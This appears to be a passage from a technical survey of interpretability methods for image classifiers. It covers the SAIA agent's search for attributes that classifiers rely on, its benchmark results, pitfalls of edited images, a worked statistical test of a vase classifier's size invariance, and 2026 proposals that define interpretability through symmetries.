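5. **Test.** A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten teddy bears with the attribute and ten without it. An image generator draws them and the classifier scores them.
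6. **Start again if necessary.** If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the language model receives the pictures and scores and begins a new round. In this example, the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so the next hypotheses concerned that.

SAIA stops after ten rounds at most, and usually after two to four. Ten rounds cost about three dollars.

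The result describes the classifier's behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats such descriptions as valuable if they help predict behaviour on new cases.

### How well SAIA finds reliance

Li and colleagues built 130 artificial models, each designed to rely on a known attribute. Each combines an object detector with a second network that checks for the attribute. One model returns its full score for a vase with flowers and a reduced score for a vase without them. The models cover 18 kinds of reliance, including colours, materials, settings, and the age or gender of people in the picture. Some reverse a stereotype, such as an apron detector that returns higher scores when men wear the aprons.

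The main measure is the share of 20 newly generated pictures for which a description correctly predicts a high or low score. SAIA's descriptions improved over the rounds and did better than a MILAN-style description and those from a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and the best of ten MAIA-style agents. However, SAIA has an advantage because this measure closely resembles the test it uses to decide when to stop. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. For models with strong reliance, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over each alternative 59 to 62 percent of the time, a modest improvement.

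SAIA also found that CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector for driving, rely on attributes in ways that had not been reported. Li and colleagues checked these findings on real photographs. The table gives average scores with and without each attribute.

| Model and object | Attribute | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
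| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | seen from the rear or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference had the same direction every time, but its size varied a lot. On real photographs, it shrank from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and doubled for pedestrians. The real photographs with and without crosswalks may differ in other ways, such as how far away the pedestrians are.

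### Reliance and invariance

If a classifier relies on the setting, changing the setting of some images changes its score by more than the tolerance, so the score is not invariant to those changes. A single well-made pair of images is enough to refute a claim that the score is invariant to such changes for every image.

Failing to find that a model relies on an attribute does not prove that the model is invariant to it, because the search may have missed the reliance. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with five models that gave a full score if either of two attributes was present. One of them, for example, detected benches and gave a full score if the bench was wooden or on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in one model, one attribute in another, and neither in the remaining three. The MAIA-style agent never found both attributes in any model.

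| Bench | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| wooden | beach | full |
| wooden | park | full |
| metal | beach | full |
| metal | park | reduced |

Changing only the material or only the setting of a wooden bench on a beach has no effect, so an agent that edits one attribute at a time could conclude that the model is invariant to both. SAIA instead concluded that the model preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops too early, once it has found one attribute, but this cannot explain the three models in which it found none. When a full score required both attributes, SAIA found both in four of five models.

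SAIA's test also compares only averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions, and it uses few pictures. Even if none of 20 independent pictures shows a change, up to 14 percent of such pictures could still show one (with 95 percent confidence).

The instructions given to SAIA mention lighting, angle and scale as possible sources of bias. None of the 130 models depends on these, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often SAIA would miss a failure of invariance to size or rotation.

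### Systems from 2026

Several newer systems also look for what changes a score rather than what leaves it unchanged. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a class using only the classifier's output probabilities. The system generates an image from a text prompt and measures the probability of the class. One language model then suggests a change, based on whether the probability rose and how much further it has to rise, and another rewrites the prompt. After up to 1,000 steps, the system returns the five single words whose images scored highest.

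For a vision transformer, these words had an average similarity of 0.49 to the true class names, compared with 0.27 to 0.40 for three methods that need the network's weights. For a ResNet-50, the similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.47 to 0.77 for the other methods. On a data set that links birds to their backgrounds, the system found "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds.

Carnemolla and colleagues give the example of the class "dog sled", which huskies, snow or people in winter clothing might also activate. If pictures of snow score highly for this class, a high score doesn't require a sled. But this doesn't show whether the network is invariant to background, which would require a sled on grass to keep its label.

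Other work changes how systems choose and check their images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises MAIA and similar methods for focusing on the images that excite a neuron most, and proposes constructing new images to check each description. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) optimises image edits to find which visual properties sway vision-language models' decisions. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA, running it for 25 rounds to label a visual concept.

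*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) comes closest to giving a written list of invariances. It describes in words both the edits that strongly affect a model's output and those that barely do. However, these are edits to text prompts for an image generator, so the method would need adapting to describe a classifier.

### Edits that change more than the named attribute

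An edited picture tests the named attribute only if nothing else that affects the classifier has changed. Moving a teacher from a classroom to a beach, for example, may also change the lighting, clothes and pose. Any of these could cause a drop in the score, or could cancel out the effect of the new background and leave the score unchanged. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends changing a single concept per picture, but also warns against changes that are too subtle.

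Even removing an object can be difficult. SAIA instructs the language model to ask the image editor to "replace" an object rather than "remove" it. A test of flowers in a vase may therefore compare the flowers with their replacement instead of with an empty vase.

Generating new pictures leaves even more room for unwanted differences. Averaging over many pictures reduces random differences but not systematic ones. For instance, Li and colleagues found that their image generator nearly always drew a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie". They then tested SAIA on a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man, and controlled how often the generator drew men. SAIA found the reliance every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. If every picture shows a man, gender doesn't vary, so its effect can't be measured. In another test, half of the requests to the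 generator produced unrelated pictures, and SAIA detected the problem in 80 percent of the corrupted trials.

The models that describe the pictures can introduce errors too. *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026) compared pictures dominated by an animal or a dish of food with pictures of the same subject in a wider scene. For some subjects, every vision-language model tested described different attributes depending on the framing, even though it recognised the subject. A difference between two descriptions therefore doesn't always mean that the attribute differs.

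A useful control is to apply an edit of similar extent that should not matter and measure how much the score changes. Someone who has not seen the scores can also check whether the edited pictures differ in anything besides the attribute.

### From a sentence to a test

The sentence "The classifier recognises vases at any size" is ambiguous, because "size" could mean the physical size of the vase or its size in the picture. An image generator asked for "a large vase" might draw a floor vase at the far end of a hall, which fills less of the picture than a small vase in close-up. "Any size" also can't be literally true, since nobody could recognise a vase one pixel high. A complete claim specifies which kind of size it means and the range of sizes it covers.

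| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Transformation | Resize the vase, keeping its base in place and the visible background unchanged |
| Range | Heights from 20 to 80 percent of the picture's height, in steps of 10 |
| Images | Photographs of one whole vase that the classifier labels "vase" at a height of 50 percent |
| Output | The label |
| Tolerance | At most 5 percent of photographs lose the label at one or more heights |

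One could test the claim with 200 such photographs in varied settings, some with flowers and some without. For each photograph, the tester cuts out the vase, fills the gap in the background, and pastes the vase back at all seven heights. This gives 1,400 pictures. The 50 percent version is the reference, so every comparison is between two pasted pictures. The original photographs should be large enough that the vase never has to be enlarged, which would blur it.

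The tester also needs the 200 backgrounds without a vase. If the classifier labels many of these "vase" too, it may be responding to the table or the room, and a stable label would show little about its response to vases.

The claim is refuted if 17 or more of the 200 photographs fail, meaning that they lose the label at one or more heights. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, 17 or more failures would occur less than 3 percent of the time. Four or fewer failures would support the claim, and 5 to 16 would leave it undecided. If the claim were refuted, the cause would still be unclear, because a larger vase also hides more of the background.

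This test would be just as necessary whether SAIA reported that the classifier prefers vases that fill the picture or reported nothing about size.

### Should symmetries define interpretability?

The vase test turns a sentence into a statement about what stays the same under a transformation. Some researchers want to define interpretability itself this way. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from the premise that existing definitions don't explain how to test whether a model is interpretable or how to build one that is. They propose four symmetries, or structure-preserving transformations:

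- **Inference equivariance:** the user can predict the model's output. Translating the input into the user's terms and reasoning from there gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
- **Information invariance:** a much smaller set of variables keeps all the information about the output.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** the model's concepts mean the same as the user's.
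- **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a family that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

The last three are meant to make the first practical to check and useful. Checking it directly would require testing every possible input, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that feature attribution, which includes saliency maps, is inadequate because it works on the original inputs instead of a smaller set of variables. They reject sparse autoencoders because they lack a well-defined structure.

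A longer paper turns the idea into measurements. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, require that any transformation that leaves the shared concepts unchanged must also leave the output unchanged:

f(gz) = f(z) whenever c(gz) = c(z),

where c(z) lists the concept scores for input z. Turning an apple upside down doesn't change its roundness or size, so a model that depends only on those two concepts must give the same output.

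For a model with one output, the violation is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the directions in which the shared concepts change. Suppose the inputs are roundness, size and background brightness, and only the first two are shared concepts. If the gradient is (3, 0, 4), the violation is 16/25, or 0.64. Like the Lie derivative, this measure covers only small changes around one input.

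This requirement differs from invariance to size. If size is one of the shared concepts, the output may depend on it, so a classifier that misses small vases could still meet the requirement. To express the vase claim, one would have to exclude size from the concepts that may affect the output.

Barbiero and colleagues also require the user and the model to agree on what "size" means. If enlarging an object raises the user's size score, it must raise the model's too. Vision-language models can fail such a test even for simple words. When shown copies of a digit with increasing amounts of red, CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2 often ranked them incorrectly. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places. These errors are a further reason to check descriptions that such models write.

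Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, start from the premise that an interpretability claim must not go beyond its evidence. For example, a correlation doesn't establish the effect of an intervention. They ask researchers to name the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the alternative explanations the evidence can't rule out. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. The paper's examples come from language models, but the same requirements apply to image classifiers.

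They see symmetries as a useful complement but object that the proposal doesn't make clear how a violation causes an existing method to fail. A user can't tell from a violation of 0.64, for example, whether a saliency map of that classifier will mislead. *The Standard Interpretable Model* rates many methods against its symmetries, but it fails TCAV and circuit analysis on output invariance because the network they analyse remains free to use other information. That reason applies whether or not a particular TCAV score is misleading. Nicolson and colleagues came closer to meeting the objection in their experiment with red triangles, where they traced a misleading TCAV score to a specific mismatch between a vector and its label.

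For the sentence about vases, Barbiero and colleagues would require an agreed meaning for "vase" and "size", an output that stays the same when only size changes, and a form simple enough for the user to predict the output from it. Joshi and colleagues would require the share of photographs that keep their label, a description of exactly how the vase was resized, and a list of explanations that the results don't rule out, such as that the classifier recognizes the vase by the flowers. They would also ask under what conditions the result should hold for other photographs.

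Joshi and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers study only the structure that fits human concepts and miss other structure that affects the model's behaviour. Model metamers illustrate this risk because there is no ordinary word for the change from a photograph to its noise-like metamer.
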